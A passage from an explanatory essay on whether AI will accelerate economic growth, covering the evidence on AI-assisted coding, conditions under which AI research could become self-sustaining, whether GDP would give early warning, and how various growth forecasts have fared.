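This is some of the best direct evidence for weak links, though it doesn't show that they are permanent. Companies could have AI review code as well as write it. Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should look at where people spend too much time and see how AI could help. The effect on releases also grew with each generation of tools, from 10% for autocomplete to 30% for all three together.

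### Whether AI research feeds on itself

AI could speed up its own development long before it speeds up the economy. The simplest test is whether AI companies are progressing faster because of AI. Anthropic checks whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and has not reported one. Yet by the company's own count, its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. As in the GitHub data, the amount of code grew much more than what the code achieved.

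Cunningham and colleagues set a different test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of better algorithms on AI ability > 1

Algorithmic efficiency, measured by how little computing is needed to train an equally able model, has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has grown at about the same rate, so the return to research effort is about 1. A gain of one point on Epoch's index requires algorithms about 15% more efficient. For the loop in which AI speeds up AI research to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 15%.

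To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume AI gave engineers no help at the start of that period and now makes them four times as productive, as Anthropic staff reported in a survey. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken about a twelvefold gain. They think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop is probably weaker than this estimate.

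However, 9% is an average over the whole period. If the entire gain had come in the last eight points, each of those would have been worth 17%, enough to pass the test. Cunningham and colleagues think AI's help is probably increasing in this way and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

The threshold is also uncertain. One estimate they cite is that algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7% and reverse the conclusion. The index gives some reason to prefer the threefold estimate. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, threefold better algorithms imply a gain of about 17 points a year, close to what Epoch observes, while tenfold better algorithms imply about 25. This check depends on compute figures, which have been scarce since 2024.

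Ord's condition applies to the more extreme case, in which ability heads towards infinity at a finite date. The generation time, which is how long one trip around the feedback loop takes, has to shrink towards zero quickly enough that the total time stays finite. Suppose AI speeds up its own development so that the first improvement takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Infinitely many improvements would then fit into four years. But if training a new model always takes at least a month, at most 48 improvements fit into four years, however large each one is.

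He thinks that is unlikely, because chips take time to make and models take time to train. He considers another path plausible, in which progress speeds up as machines take over from researchers, continues at a faster exponential rate and eventually levels off. The middle of this path resembles one of Hanson's jumps between eras, except that the growth rate changes more gradually. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

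AI research could pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold and accelerate for some time without ever meeting Ord's condition. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't prove or rule out an explosion, because the returns may change later. Faster AI research also might not speed up economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues think the early gains would be largest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. Outside those fields, a lack of good training data could hold progress back.

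### Whether GDP would give a warning

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that AI could change the world irreversibly before GDP shows anything unusual. AI's abilities raise growth only after companies have built products, factories and robots, but political or military power could shift sooner. For instance, a system that costs a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but a government might find it well worth the price. He adds that GDP could also accelerate years before any such turning point.

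His historical example is European conquest. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still close to its old trend.

A critic replied that growth had already changed in the places that mattered. Britain's population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500, which was fast for the time, and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened his example. The English productivity estimates also support the critic, but nobody at the time would have noticed growth that slow.

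So world GDP is a poor early warning, and figures for the frontier economy are only somewhat better. Going by the revenue table, AI sales could triple for two more years while adding less than a percentage point to world growth. GDP also misses free use of AI, and Cunningham and colleagues cite a study finding that chatbots are worth substantially more to consumers than companies earn from them. GDP still matters for economic growth itself, because if AI transforms production, the change will eventually appear in output.

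### Current forecasts

Economists' short-term forecasts assume the investment boom will continue. Michael Pearce of Oxford Economics expects American growth in 2027 to be above most forecasters' estimates but increasingly reliant on capital spending, according to RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026). The executives in the survey of 5,000 firms expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. That is near the middle of the task-based estimates and far above Acemoglu's.

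AI researchers mostly forecast AI progress rather than GDP. In August 2025, a group of experts gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029, and a group of skilled forecasters gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is compatible with ordinary economic growth in 2029, because such a system would have to get through the slow stages that Demirer and colleagues measured before it could raise economic growth.

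### How the predictions have fared

Roodman's fitted curve has been the least accurate, because growth has stayed near 3% a year, less than half of what the curve implies. If growth returned to the old pattern at the earliest date Christiano considers, it would average 7% a year between 2025 and 2035. It has started well below that, but his later starting dates are still possible.

The view that one technology after another sustains steady growth fits these years best. American productivity growth is near its long-run rate, and AI has produced an investment boom like the one in computing. The weak-link view also correctly implied that a large increase in code would lead to a much smaller rise in finished software products.

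These successes are weaker evidence than they appear, because most of the other views predicted nearly the same thing for this period. In Hanson's example, a new era barely shows in the growth figures until shortly before it arrives. Davidson's case for explosive growth depends on machines that can replace people in almost every job, which don't exist yet. Acemoglu's estimated effect is too small to detect in productivity figures, which official revisions can change by 0.2 points.

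Aschenbrenner forecasts growth of 30% or more by the end of this decade. Even if AI revenue tripled every year, world growth in the table above would reach only about 8% in 2030 and would not pass 30% until 2032, so his forecast would require AI's users to gain much more from it than they pay for it.
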